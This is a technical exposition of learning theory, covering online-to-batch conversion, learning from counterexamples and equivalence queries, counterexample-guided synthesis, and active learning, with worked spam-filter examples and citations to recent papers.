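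Rules that output numbers, such as the probability that a message is spam, can also be averaged. Under a convex loss, the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses, so the guarantee also holds for the averaged rule. For example, if two rules give a spam message probabilities of 0.6 and 1, their squared losses are 0.16 and 0, which average 0.08. The average prediction, 0.8, has a loss of 0.04. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) point out in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* that under squared loss this reduction is exactly the variance of the rules' predictions.

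They also proved that averaging can slow learning. With finitely many candidate rules and one fixed problem, if a learner picks the rule with the lowest loss on its sample, the probability that it misses a best rule falls exponentially as the sample grows. Conversions that average cannot match this exponential speed, probably because a plain average of $T$ rules always gives weight $1/T$ to the first, uninformed one.

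The averaging argument does not apply to plain labels, because a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise is not convex. The rules can take a majority vote instead. The vote errs only where at least half of the rules err, so its risk is at most twice their average risk, or 25.5% in the worked case. This bound covers the worst case, in which many rules err on the same inputs. If 1,000 rules each err on a separate thousandth of the inputs, the vote never errs.

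Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Averaging*, improved on the random draw without ever doing worse in expectation. Their simplest case has two rules and one fresh test example for each. If exactly one rule passes its test, the learner uses that rule, and otherwise it tosses a coin. For rules that are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{(a-b)^2}{2}.$$

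Choosing between two rules by a coin toss gives 70% accuracy on average if the rules are 90% and 50% accurate. Testing each rule on one new example and favoring the one that does better raises this to 78%. In a stream, each rule from the first half of the run is tested on its own example from the second half. The mistakes made during the run cannot in general replace these extra tests. If the second rule may depend on how the first one did, any uneven weighting of the two does worse than a coin toss on some problem.

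### When someone picks the stream for its difficulty

The conversion requires the chance of a mistake in round $t$ to equal the risk of $h_t$. If a critic picks example $t$ because $h_t$ fails on it, the chance of a mistake is 1, whatever the risk of $h_t$. After 1,000 such rounds, the bound on the average risk exceeds 100%, even if every rule errs on only one message in a million. Guarantees for training on counterexamples exist, but they come from other arguments. In one of them, an online learner cycles through a fixed sample until no permitted alteration of any example fools it.

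A good online record can also be nearly meaningless unless we assume that the future resembles the past. Perdomo and Recht discuss forecasting a basketball player's free throws. A forecaster could copy the last result, announcing a 100% chance after every hit and a 0% chance after every miss. Over $T$ shots, the average forecast would differ from the player's actual hit rate by at most $1/T$, for any sequence of hits and misses.

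A milder critic draws examples independently from a distribution with more hard cases than the real one. The conversion still holds, but it now bounds the risk on the critic's distribution.

Suppose 99% of the cases in deployment are easy and 1% are hard. Rule A errs on 1% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, and rule B errs on 3% and 10%. In deployment, A errs on 1.49% of cases and B on 3.07%. On a stream that mixes easy and hard cases evenly, A errs on 25.5% and B on 6.5%. Over 10,000 rounds of that stream, A would make about 2,550 errors and B about 650, so a learner with low regret has to perform about as well as B. If A and B were the only rules, Hedge would put nearly all its weight on B. The final rule would then make about twice as many errors in deployment as A, even though every guarantee held.

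Whether this is a bad outcome depends on how one judges success. A has the lower average error today, but B does better on the worst type of case, where it errs on 10% against A's 50%. B also has the lower average once hard cases exceed about 4.8% of the total, so it is the safer choice if their share may grow. A learner that knows the true proportions could use importance weighting, counting each hard example as 0.02 of an example and each easy one as 1.98, but this would restore the preference for A.

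If the inputs reveal which cases are hard, the learner can use A on the easy cases and B on the hard ones, and it then errs on only 1.09% of cases in deployment. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives an online-to-batch conversion with a guarantee of this type. Its final rule is randomized and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule in the class on every group that makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the data. The number of i.i.d. examples that suffices grows like $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$, so the bound is 2,500 times as large for a group that makes up 1% of the data as for one that makes up half. This is a fairly good argument for searching out hard cases, provided that the learner can tell them from easy ones.

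### Keeping a representative sample

A learner may want to store a random sample of a long stream to check later rules against. Any random sample is enough if the stream is i.i.d., but an opponent may watch the sampler and choose later items in response, as in the sampling result behind the optimal regret bound.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev studied this game in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (2019) and found that a simple attack can defeat the sampler. With spam scores, the opponent could repeatedly send a score from the middle of the remaining range, then go higher if the learner keeps it and lower if the learner discards it. All the kept scores then lie below all the discarded ones, so a learner that kept 100 of 10,000 messages would hold exactly the 100 lowest scores. Like the binary-search opponent who defeats every learner of thresholds, this opponent needs extremely precise scores.

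Alon and colleagues determined when sampling is safe. They call a sample an $\varepsilon$-approximation if, for every set in some family, the set's share of the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of its share of the stream. To apply this to learning, one can take, for each rule in the class, the set of examples that the rule gets wrong. An $\varepsilon$-approximation then gives every rule's error rate on the stream to within $\varepsilon$. Their condition for a fixed sample size, a finite Littlestone dimension $d$, is necessary as well as sufficient, and the size needed is at most of order

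$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this is about 5,200 examples times a constant, even if the stream contains billions. The learner can use very simple methods, such as keeping each example with a fixed probability. The proofs rely heavily on inequalities for fair games, as *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) explains, so they closely resemble the argument for online-to-batch conversion.

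The sample represents the stream, which may differ from the data seen in deployment. If a critic makes half of the stream hard, about half of the sample will be hard, and rule B will do better on it than rule A. The learner must also choose which examples to keep without regard to its own errors, because a sample of only past mistakes is a poor guide to any rule's error rate on the stream.

### Why a test set wears out

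In online-to-batch conversion, the learner tests its current rule on each example before training on that example. Developers often instead set aside a test set, look at the model's failures on it, and train on those failures.

Suppose a filter errs on 50 of 1,000 test messages. Its developer adds those 50 messages, with their correct labels, to a list that the filter checks first. The test error falls from 5% to 0, but the filter still errs on about 5% of new mail. Training the filter on the 50 messages instead might reduce its errors on new mail, but the old test set can't show this, because the filter with the list also gets a perfect score.

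Repeated use can make a test set misleading even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so every rule is right on half of all new examples. A developer writes 501 random rules, scores each on the same 1,000 test examples, reverses those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote of all 501. After the reversals, the rules average about 51.3% on the test set, purely by luck. The vote combines these small advantages and gets about 71% of the test set right, but its accuracy on new examples is still 50%.

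The number of rules the developer could have ended up with explains the gap. If someone fixes $N$ rules before seeing any scores, then with 95% confidence all their error rates on $n$ test examples are within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40N)}{2n}}$$

of their true risks. With 1,000 test examples, this margin is 4.3 percentage points for one rule and 6.4 for 100 rules. The developer's final vote depends on 501 yes-or-no results, so it could have been any of $2^{501}$ rules. For that many rules, the margin is 42 points.

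A simple enough hypothesis class prevents the problem. Alon and colleagues recall the classical result that an i.i.d. sample of order $(d_{VC} + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d_{VC}$ is the VC dimension, is enough to estimate the error rates of all rules in a class simultaneously to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. If the developer only adjusts a cutoff on a spam score, a reasonably large test set can be reused any number of times with little harm. This argument gives no useful protection for large neural networks, whose hypothesis classes are much richer.

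Testing a new model on the old model's failures also distorts the comparison, because the old model gets all of them wrong by construction. If two filters each misclassify 5% of mail and have half of their failures in common, the second gets half of the first one's failures right, which looks like a large improvement. But their overall error rates are the same, because the second filter fails on an equal number of messages that the first classified correctly, and the test set contains none of those. A fair comparison needs new messages that neither filter helped to select.

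## Learning from counterexamples to the current rule

A learner that receives only counterexamples cannot estimate its error rate, so online-to-batch conversion fails for it. It can still reach a rule that is correct on every input if someone always finds a counterexample when one exists. Angluin (1988) based a formal model on this condition in *Queries and Concept Learning*.

### Equivalence queries

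In Angluin's model, a teacher knows the target rule $c$, which gives every input its true label, and the learner knows a hypothesis class that contains $c$. An equivalence query has four steps:

1. The learner proposes a complete rule $h$.
2. If $h$ and $c$ agree on every input, the teacher accepts and learning ends.
3. Otherwise the teacher returns a counterexample $x$ together with its true label $c(x)$.
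4. The learner uses the counterexample to choose its next proposal.

The teacher may return any counterexample, and the learner's guarantee has to hold whichever one the teacher picks. The learner's efficiency is measured by the number of proposals it makes.

Angluin gives the example of a learner that knows nothing about poker and has to work out when one hand beats another. It might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could answer with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the first hand fits the rule but loses, which shows that the rule is too broad. Or the teacher could answer with a queen-high hand against a jack-high hand, where the first hand wins without fitting the rule, which shows that the rule is too narrow. The learner cannot choose which kind of counterexample it gets.

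### A counterexample is a mistake

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, showed that equivalence queries and online learning are nearly the same problem. At any moment, a deterministic online learner has a current rule, explicit or implicit, that maps each input to the label the learner would predict if that input came next.

An online learner can learn from equivalence queries by proposing its current rule to the teacher. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner takes it as its next input. The current rule gets this input wrong, so the learner updates and proposes its new rule. Every proposal after the first follows a mistake, so a learner with a mistake bound of $M$ needs at most $M+1$ proposals. For the spam filter with 1,024 possible cutoffs, halving therefore finds the cutoff within 11 proposals.

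Conversely, a learner that uses equivalence queries can be turned into an online learner. Its current proposal labels the incoming examples. When a label is wrong, that example serves as the counterexample, and the learner proposes a new rule. The number of mistakes is therefore at most the number of proposals. A learner built this way changes its rule only after a mistake, and Littlestone showed that any online learner can be made to do the same without raising its mistake bound.

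A learner can therefore learn any class with a mistake bound $M$ from counterexamples alone, as long as it may propose whatever rule it currently uses. After at most $M$ counterexamples, the critic can find no more, so the learner's last rule has no errors. This guarantee doesn't depend on a probability distribution, so it still holds if the mix of inputs changes after training.

Its weak point is that it needs a teacher who can confirm that a rule is right everywhere. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect this of a human expert, and suggested testing each proposal on random labelled examples instead. Any example the proposal gets wrong serves as the counterexample, and if it gets them all right, the learner stops. If the $i$-th proposal is tested on enough examples that a bad rule would pass with probability below $\delta/2^i$, the total chance of accepting a bad rule stays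 below $\delta$, however many proposals there are. For the spam filter, fewer than 1,600 random messages are enough to be 95% sure that the accepted cutoff errs on at most 5% of mail. This guarantee is weaker because it covers most inputs from one distribution instead of all inputs.

### One spammer among a thousand senders

Suppose exactly one of $n$ senders is a spammer, and each rule in the class blocks exactly one sender. Learning theorists call this class the singletons.

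If the learner must propose rules from the class, an opponent can make the search as slow as possible. Whenever the learner proposes blocking a sender, the opponent replies that this sender is harmless. The reply is a counterexample, but it eliminates only the proposed rule. The opponent can force 999 proposals with 1,000 senders, and 1,048,575 with $2^{20}$ senders. Angluin used this class to show how much harder it can be to find the exact rule than a good approximation. By her argument, even with $2^{20}$ senders, 675 random labelled messages are enough to be 95% sure of a rule that errs on at most 5% of mail, because a spammer who never appears in the sample probably sends very little.

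An online learner makes at most one mistake on the same class. It treats every sender as harmless until a spam message arrives, which identifies the spammer. This doesn't contradict Littlestone's translation, because the learner's first rule, which blocks nobody, is not in the class. If the learner can propose that rule, the only possible counterexample is the spammer, so one counterexample ends the search.

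*Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) explains the gap between these results by characterizing worst-case learning from equivalence queries with two quantities, the Littlestone dimension and the strong consistency dimension. The strong consistency dimension measures, roughly, how many labelled inputs it can take to show that a labelling matches no rule in the class. For singletons it is $n$, since the labelling that blocks nobody could still match a rule in the class until someone has checked every sender.

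Choosing the counterexample at random also solves the problem. If the learner proposes blocking sender 17 and the spammer is sender 640, the proposal and the target disagree only about those two senders. A random choice between them reveals the spammer half the time. On average, the learner identifies the spammer after about two rejected proposals, whether there are a thousand senders or a billion.

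The opponent's 999 replies and the single reply that reveals the spammer are all errors of the current rule, and the learner trains on all of them. But some errors carry much more information than others, so a stream chosen to make the learner fail does not necessarily teach it much.

### Counterexamples that would be the same if the roles were swapped

Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, returned to Angluin's model because of how companies now update their products. Developers release a language model, users flag particular responses, and the developers then revise and re-release it. The feedback concerns the released model's errors, as in an equivalence query, but users are not trying to slow the developers down, so Braverman and colleagues looked for a weaker opponent.

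Their restriction is that the counterexample generator must be symmetric, meaning that it would choose the same input, or choose each input with the same probability, if the proposal and the target swapped places. Random counterexamples meet this condition. So does a fixed list of tests run in order until one fails, since the first input on which two rules disagree doesn't depend on which rule is correct. The opponent in the spammer example is not symmetric, because it always names the sender that the proposal blocks.

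For a finite class with Littlestone dimension $d$, they proved that a learner confined to the class needs at most $2d+1$ proposals on average against any symmetric generator. For the spammer example, where $d = 1$, the bound is three proposals, two rejected and one correct.

In the proof, let $k$ be the Littlestone dimension of the rules that fit every counterexample so far, and call a round wasted if the dimension is still $k$ afterward. Suppose the learner proposes $h$, the target is $c$, and the counterexample is $x$. The round is wasted only if the surviving rules that agree with $c$ about $x$ have dimension $k$. If the learner had proposed $c$ and the target were $h$, the round would be wasted only if the surviving rules that agree with $h$ about $x$ had dimension $k$. These two sets of rules cannot both have dimension $k$, which is also why every mistake of the Standard Optimal Algorithm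 lowers the dimension. A symmetric generator returns $x$ with the same probability in either case, so the probabilities of a wasted round in the two cases add up to at most 1.

If the opponent drew the target at random and the learner drew its proposal with the same probabilities, at most half the rounds would be wasted on average. The learner doesn't know those probabilities. But for finite games, John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some fixed way of randomizing the proposal does equally well against every target. If $E_k$ is the expected number of proposals still to come, then

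$$E_k \le 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_k + \tfrac{1}{2}E_{k-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_k \le E_{k-1} + 2.$$

A single surviving rule needs one proposal, so $E_0 = 1$ and $E_d \le 2d+1$.

Braverman and colleagues also proved that no learner can do much better, because every class has a symmetric generator that forces at least $d/2$ proposals on average. This generator returns the input at which the proposal and the target take different branches of a shattered tree, and each counterexample moves the learner down at most two levels on average. The optimal number of proposals is therefore proportional to $d$ for every finite class.

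When counterexamples come at random from a known distribution, the learner doesn't need to randomize. It can score each surviving rule by how often the survivors that agree with it on a random input keep the full dimension $k$, and propose the rule with the highest score. The proposal and the target score equally on inputs where they agree. Where they disagree, the proposal must keep the full dimension at least as often as the target, so the target does so at most half the time. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* had already proved a bound in terms of $d$ for random counterexamples, by a more complicated argument.

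### What the guarantee requires

The average of $2d+1$ proposals assumes that the learner knows how the generator picks its counterexamples. Developers rarely know this about their users. Symmetry is also a strong assumption, because people notice spam in their inbox more readily than a harmless message in their spam folder and so tend to report one type of error. In the spammer example this habit helps, because the first complaint identifies the spammer. Users who complained only about wrongly blocked mail would unintentionally behave like the hostile opponent.

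Users also tend to flag a response as wrong without supplying a correct one. With two labels this makes no difference, since the other label must be right. With $k$ labels, Braverman and colleagues proved that a learner needs at most on the order of $d \cdot k \log k$ proposals, and for some classes no learner can improve on this bound. For 100 labels, $k \log k$ is about 460, so a learner can need hundreds of times as many proposals when the critic only points out errors as when the critic corrects them. A language model can give so many different responses that, if each one counts as a label, the bound is too large to be useful.

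The class must also be finite. Suppose there are infinitely many senders, numbered 1, 2, 3, …, and sender $m$ writes a fraction $2^{-m}$ of all mail. If the learner blocks sender 5 and the spammer is sender 30, a random counterexample is sender 5 in all but about one case in 33 million. An opponent can make the search arbitrarily long by choosing a spammer far enough down the list, although the Littlestone dimension is still 1. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) shows that a bound of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors, holds again if the target is also drawn at random from a known distribution.

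The failure matters less than it seems to, because a learner that blocks sender 20 by mistake errs on only about one message in a million. Braverman and colleagues suggest counting how many random inputs it takes to find a counterexample. If it takes about $m$ inputs, the rule's error rate is probably around $1/m$, so the search also gives an estimate of the rule's accuracy.

### Why a majority vote may not be an answer

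Braverman and colleagues give practical reasons for confining the learner to the class, even though a single rule from outside it solved the spammer problem. Developers usually update a model by adjusting the parameters of a fixed architecture, which keeps it in the same class. A vote among many models would also take more computation to run.

Their other reason is that a majority vote can produce a meaningless answer. Suppose the learner has to find someone's ranking of three films, and the surviving candidates are the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority predictions form a cycle, which is not a ranking. Halving would still converge quickly if it could propose such answers, but a user would reject this one as nonsense before checking any pair.

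### Checking a program against a specification

Angluin's model is useful when checking a proposed rule is easier than finding one. If a teacher already knows the target rule, as the model assumes, there may be little need for a learner.

Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, often has this property. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a method in which a programmer writes a partial program, called a sketch, and a computer fills in the low-level details by counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). CEGIS needs a specification, a precise statement of what the finished program must do. A learner proposes a program that meets the specification on the inputs collected so far, and a checker looks for any other input on which the program fails. If the checker finds one, that input joins the collection and the learner tries again.

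*Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) illustrates the loop with a search for a function $g$ of a real number. The learner proposes $g(x) = x$, and the checker refutes it with a counterexample. (If the requirement were that $g$ is never negative, $x = -1$ would be one.) The learner adds the counterexample to its constraints and proposes $g(x) = x^2$. The checker finds no counterexample, which proves that the function meets the requirement for every real number.

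As *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) explains, the checker determines whether any input could violate the specification, typically by using a program that solves logical formulas. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver shows that there is no solution, the program is correct. No checker could reach that conclusion by trying numbers one at a time. The checker therefore needs a specification that covers every input, a way to decide whether a violation exists, and the ability to produce one when it does. Nobody can write such a specification for spam. Some work on robustness avoids this problem by checking only altered versions of inputs whose labels are already known, which is what an attack oracle does.

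Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, point out that synthesis researchers design the checker as part of the solution, whereas machine learning usually takes its source of examples as given. If the checker's answers are always correct, as they assume, the loop is certain to end when the set of candidate programs is finite but may run forever when it is infinite. The number of counterexamples needed is at least the teaching dimension, which measures how many examples a helpful teacher needs to single out a program. In an earlier paper, *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), they showed that always returning the smallest counterexample does not let the loop find programs that it otherwise couldn't, although smaller counterexamples might still speed up the search.

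### Language models that learn from a checker

In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the learner. It had to infer a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, from strings that do and do not match it. An exact check is possible because software can combine two regular expressions into a simple machine that accepts exactly the strings on which they disagree. If the machine accepts nothing, the expressions are equivalent. Otherwise, any string it accepts is a counterexample.

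On the hardest problems in two collections, the model's success rate was 3.2% and 38.9% with ordinary prompting on labelled strings, and 38.1% and 74.1% with the improved system. Counterexamples were only part of the difference, because the improved system also had the model explain what was wrong with its previous attempt and grouped similar counterexamples into one pattern. For example, S[0-9]#run stands for ten strings that differ only in the digit.

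The system also checked each new proposal against the counterexamples the model had already seen, because proposals often did not fit them. Liu and colleagues had to send such proposals back for repair. The mistake bounds for halving and for Braverman and colleagues' learner assume that a refuted rule never returns, which a language model alone does not guarantee.

### A system named after Popper

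*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) presents Popper, a system named after the philosopher that learns logic programs, which are sets of logical rules. It treats a failed test as a refutation and deduces which other programs must also be wrong. It is unrelated to the POPPER of *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), in which language-model agents design statistical tests of a given hypothesis.

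In the main example, the system has to learn what "the last element of a list" means. It receives two examples of correct answers, "a" for l-a-u-r-a and "e" for p-e-n-e-l-o-p-e, and two of wrong answers, "m" for e-m-m-a and "e" for j-a-m-e-s. It starts with eight candidate programs.

Popper first proposes that the answer is the first element of the list. This program gets neither correct answer, so it is too specific. Adding conditions could only make it accept fewer answers, so Popper discards the two candidates that add them, including "the first element, provided that it is also the last".

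Popper next proposes a program that returns the second element. By coincidence, this gives the correct answer for both l-a-u-r-a and p-e-n-e-l-o-p-e, but it also accepts "m" for e-m-m-a. The program is too general, and adding alternatives could only make it accept more, so Popper discards the two candidates that extend it this way. The third proposal, which reverses the list and takes the first element, passes every test, and Popper returns it. After two failures, Popper had eliminated six of the eight candidates, four of them without a test. This saving is essential for larger problems, since one of Cropper and Morel's experiments had about $10^{16}$ possible rules.

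If a program gets none of the correct answers, Popper can usually also discard larger programs that include it as one alternative among several. Any of these that work would still work without the useless part, so a shorter solution always remains. Because Popper tries short programs first, Cropper and Morel could prove that it returns the shortest program that fits all the examples, if one exists. Karl Popper similarly preferred simple hypotheses. The proof covers only programs that are certain to finish running, and in practice the system stops slow ones after a time limit. More recent versions add a step that combines programs, according to *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025).

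*Learning Higher-Order Programs without Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2021) describes Popper as based on CEGIS, but its checker has a much easier job because it runs each program on a fixed list of examples and never looks for new inputs. Without e-m-m-a on the list, the program "the second element" would have passed, because it also rejects "e" for j-a-m-e-s. Popper learns more from each refutation than ordinary training does, but it never collects new evidence, a limitation Buchholz and Raidl saw in neural networks.

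The 2020 version also has no protection against wrong labels. If someone had mistakenly listed "a" as a wrong answer for e-m-m-a, the correct program would have failed its test, and Popper would have discarded it along with every more general program.

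## Letting the learner choose which examples to learn from

With equivalence queries, a teacher chooses the counterexamples, but a learner can also choose its own examples. In active learning, it chooses which unlabeled inputs a person should label. Once it has labels, it can choose which examples to train on most. It can select known errors only after labeling, because it cannot know that its rule is wrong about an input until it has seen the label.

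Active learning exists because labels take far more work to obtain than inputs. Zhu (2023) reports in *Interactive Machine Learning* that 48,940 annotators in 167 countries took more than two years to label the roughly 15 million images in ImageNet.

### Asking where the surviving rules disagree

Suppose each message has a spam score between 0 and 1, and messages above an unknown cutoff are spam. A learner needs no more than 104 random labelled messages to be 99% sure of an error rate of at most 5%. If it gets the same 104 messages without labels, it can sort them by score and ask for the label of the middle one. If that message is spam, so is everything above it, and the learner moves to the middle of the lower half. The cutoff can fall in 105 places among the messages, so seven questions are enough to determine all 104 labels. Wang and Dughmi (2026) give the general comparison in *On the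 Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ random labels but only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen ones, so an error rate a thousand times lower takes about ten more questions.

In 1994 David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner published a method that works on a stream of inputs and for any hypothesis class. It keeps every rule in the class that fits the labels so far, and requests the label of a new input only if two of the remaining rules disagree about it. If they all agree, their prediction must be correct, provided that some rule in the class is always right.

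For cutoffs, the learner asks about message $t$ only if that message is closer to the true cutoff than every earlier message on its side. Random messages arrive in no particular order, so the chance of this is at most $1/t$ for each side. The expected number of questions in $T$ messages is therefore at most

$$2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{T}\right),$$

which is about 10 for 104 messages and about 20 for 10,000. The learner ends with exactly the rules it would have kept if someone had labelled everything.

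Choosing inputs on which the surviving rules disagree is related to looking for errors, but the two differ. If the true rule is among the survivors, every input that the current rule gets wrong lies in this region of disagreement, so the learner loses nothing by ignoring other inputs. But the learner's prediction for an input in the region may be right, and the label is useful either way. Asking about the middle of the surviving range of cutoffs halves the range whatever the answer, whereas a learner that always follows the lowest surviving cutoff may eliminate only one cutoff with each mistake.

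How many labels the disagreement rule saves depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, defines the disagreement coefficient using the rules that differ from the true one on at most a share $r$ of inputs. The coefficient is the largest value, over all $r$ above $\varepsilon$, of the share of inputs on which at least two of these rules disagree, divided by $r$. For cutoffs it is at most 2, because these rules disagree on at most a share $r$ of inputs on each side of the true cutoff.

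The disagreement coefficient can be as large as $1/\varepsilon$. Suppose that each rule marks an interval of scores as spam, and that the true interval is empty. Every short interval is then nearly correct, and together the short intervals cover all the scores. The learner has to keep asking for labels across the whole range, much as it does when looking for one spammer among a thousand senders.

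### Questions about invented inputs

In 2015, Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang used a measure called the star number to show exactly which classes allow the exponential saving when some rule is always right. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains one base rule and, for each input in the set, another rule that differs from the base rule on that input alone. The spammer problem with $n$ senders has a star number of $n$, because a rule that blocks one sender differs from the rule that blocks nobody on that sender alone. If the star number is finite, a learner that picks its questions from a pool of unlabelled inputs needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels. If the star number is infinite, the learner needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels in the worst case.

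A learner that may invent inputs can sometimes escape this limit. Wang and Dughmi's examples give these worst-case numbers of labels, ignoring constants:

| Rules | Random inputs | Chosen from a pool | Invented inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs on a line | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Intervals on a line | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ |
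| Straight lines dividing a plane | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

The last row is easier to understand when all the inputs lie on a circle and the true line separates just one of them from the rest. A learner that can ask only about points on the circle has to check the inputs one at a time. If it can also ask about distant points, it can find the right direction by binary search, because far from the centre the side that the line cuts off covers nearly half of all directions.

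Sharma shows that a large enough pool can sometimes replace invented inputs. For lines and planes through a fixed centre, the learner needs almost as few labels as with invented inputs if the pool eventually covers every direction (or its opposite) and no plane through the centre has positive probability. However, it may need many more unlabelled inputs. In three or more dimensions, for any pool size fixed in advance, some distribution that meets both conditions still requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels.

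Worst-case analysis can also be too pessimistic about a particular problem. In *Universal Rates for Active Learning*, Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues fix the data distribution and true rule first, and only then let the number of labels grow. For intervals, the error eventually falls exponentially. Once the learner has found one message inside the interval, it can find the two cutoffs by binary search. Finding that first message is the hard part, and an outside critic would help most there, since a single counterexample to "nothing is spam" supplies it.

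Letting learners invent their own inputs failed in one of its first practical trials. *Active Property Testing*, by Balcan, Blais and colleagues, describes experiments on handwritten digits in which learners constructed their own images and did poorly. Only a tiny fraction of possible pixel arrangements look like digits, and an algorithm cannot easily construct new ones that do. Binary search between a picture of a 5 and a picture of a 7 soon reaches an image that is neither, and a person asked to label it can only guess. The paper also mentions medical diagnosis, where researchers can test any patient in a database but cannot find out whether the same patient would still be ill at a different height. Active learning therefore mostly selects from a pool of real inputs, which limits it to problems that already appear in that pool.

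### Sampling bias and importance weighting

Choosing examples by their usefulness makes the labelled set unrepresentative. Suppose a filter gives each message a score and marks those above a cutoff as spam. Mail below 0.2 is harmless, disguised spam with scores near 0.25 makes up 10% of mail, harmless messages between 0.3 and 0.5 make up 1%, and mail above 0.5 is spam. A cutoff at 0.5 misses the disguised spam and so misclassifies 10% of messages. A cutoff at 0.2 misclassifies only the harmless 1% between 0.3 and 0.5.

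A learner that has seen a harmless message scoring 0.1 and a spam message scoring 0.9 might set its first cutoff at 0.5 and always request the label of the message closest to its cutoff. Those labels would all agree with the cutoff, so the learner would never request the label of a message scoring 0.25. Further labels would only increase its confidence in a rule ten times worse than the best one.

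Importance weighting repairs this. The learner asks for the label of input $x_t$ with some probability $p_t$ that is never zero, and counts the example $1/p_t$ times if it asks. For any rule $h$, the expected contribution of the example to the total loss is

$$p_t \cdot \frac{1}{p_t}\,\ell(h(x_t), y_t) + (1-p_t)\cdot 0 = \ell(h(x_t), y_t),$$

exactly what it would have contributed if the learner had asked for every label. The weighted average loss is therefore right on average for every rule in the class.

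In the spam example, the learner could request labels for every message within 0.05 of its cutoff and for each of the others with probability 1/20. Of the roughly 1,000 disguised spam messages among 10,000, it would receive labels for about 50 and count each one 20 times. It would therefore estimate about 1,000 errors for the cutoff at 0.5 and only about 100 for the cutoff at 0.2. Sampling the other messages requires fewer than 500 additional labels. Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable, though. If $p_t$ is 1/1,000, a single mislabelled message can count as a thousand errors.

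*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) describes a complete learner based on this idea that uses only ordinary training. For each new input, the learner finds the rule with the lowest weighted error and the lowest-error rule that gives the input the opposite label. If their weighted errors are nearly equal, it asks for the label. Otherwise, the probability of asking falls as the gap between them grows.

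### What noise leaves of the savings

With noisy labels, the method of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner can discard the best rule after one bad label. A learner has to wait until a rule is statistically worse than another before discarding it. *Activized Learning* (2011) credits the $A^2$ algorithm, by Balcan, Alina Beygelzimer and John Langford, with the first real progress on this problem.

Nearly all the methods that followed rely on an observation that *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) states clearly: to find out which of two rules is better, a learner only needs labels where they disagree. Suppose two rules err on 4.5% and 5.5% of messages. They disagree on at most 10% of messages, and if they disagree on the full 10%, the better rule is right on 55% of those. About 600 labels from the region of disagreement are then enough to identify the better rule with 95% confidence. A learner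 that labels messages at random would need about 6,000 labels to get 600 from that region.

More generally, let $\beta$ be the error rate of the best rule. Two rules that both err at a rate of about $\beta$ disagree on at most about a fraction $2\beta$ of the inputs. Detecting a difference of $\varepsilon$ between their error rates takes on the order of $(\beta/\varepsilon)^2$ labels if the learner samples only inputs where they disagree, and $\beta/\varepsilon^2$ if it samples from all inputs. The active learner therefore needs only about a fraction $\beta$ of the labels.

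Extending this to a whole class is much harder, because the region where some pair of good rules disagrees can be far larger than the region for any one pair. Earlier bounds therefore contained an additional factor, such as the disagreement coefficient, which could cancel the reduction in labels. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed this factor from the leading term. For every class, the leading term in the optimal number of labels is now known to be that of passive learning multiplied by a factor proportional to $\beta$, the error rate of the best rule in the class. In many classes $\beta$ is a few per cent, so the reduction can be large.

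The lower-order terms still matter. If $\beta = 0$, the leading term vanishes, and the remaining terms must account for all the labels needed when some rule is perfect. For classes with an infinite star number, such as intervals, this takes at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels. With $\beta = 5\%$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the leading term $(\beta/\varepsilon)^2$ is 25 and $1/\varepsilon$ is 100 (both in units of the class's VC dimension, ignoring constants). The leading term exceeds $1/\varepsilon$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below $\beta^2$, or 0.25%. The leading term for random sampling is about 500, so choosing examples still saves labels at $\varepsilon = 1\%$, but by less than the factor of 20 suggests.

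For comparison, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) gives the optimal number of random examples as order $(d_{VC} + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ when some rule makes no errors, and order $(d_{VC} + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ without that assumption.

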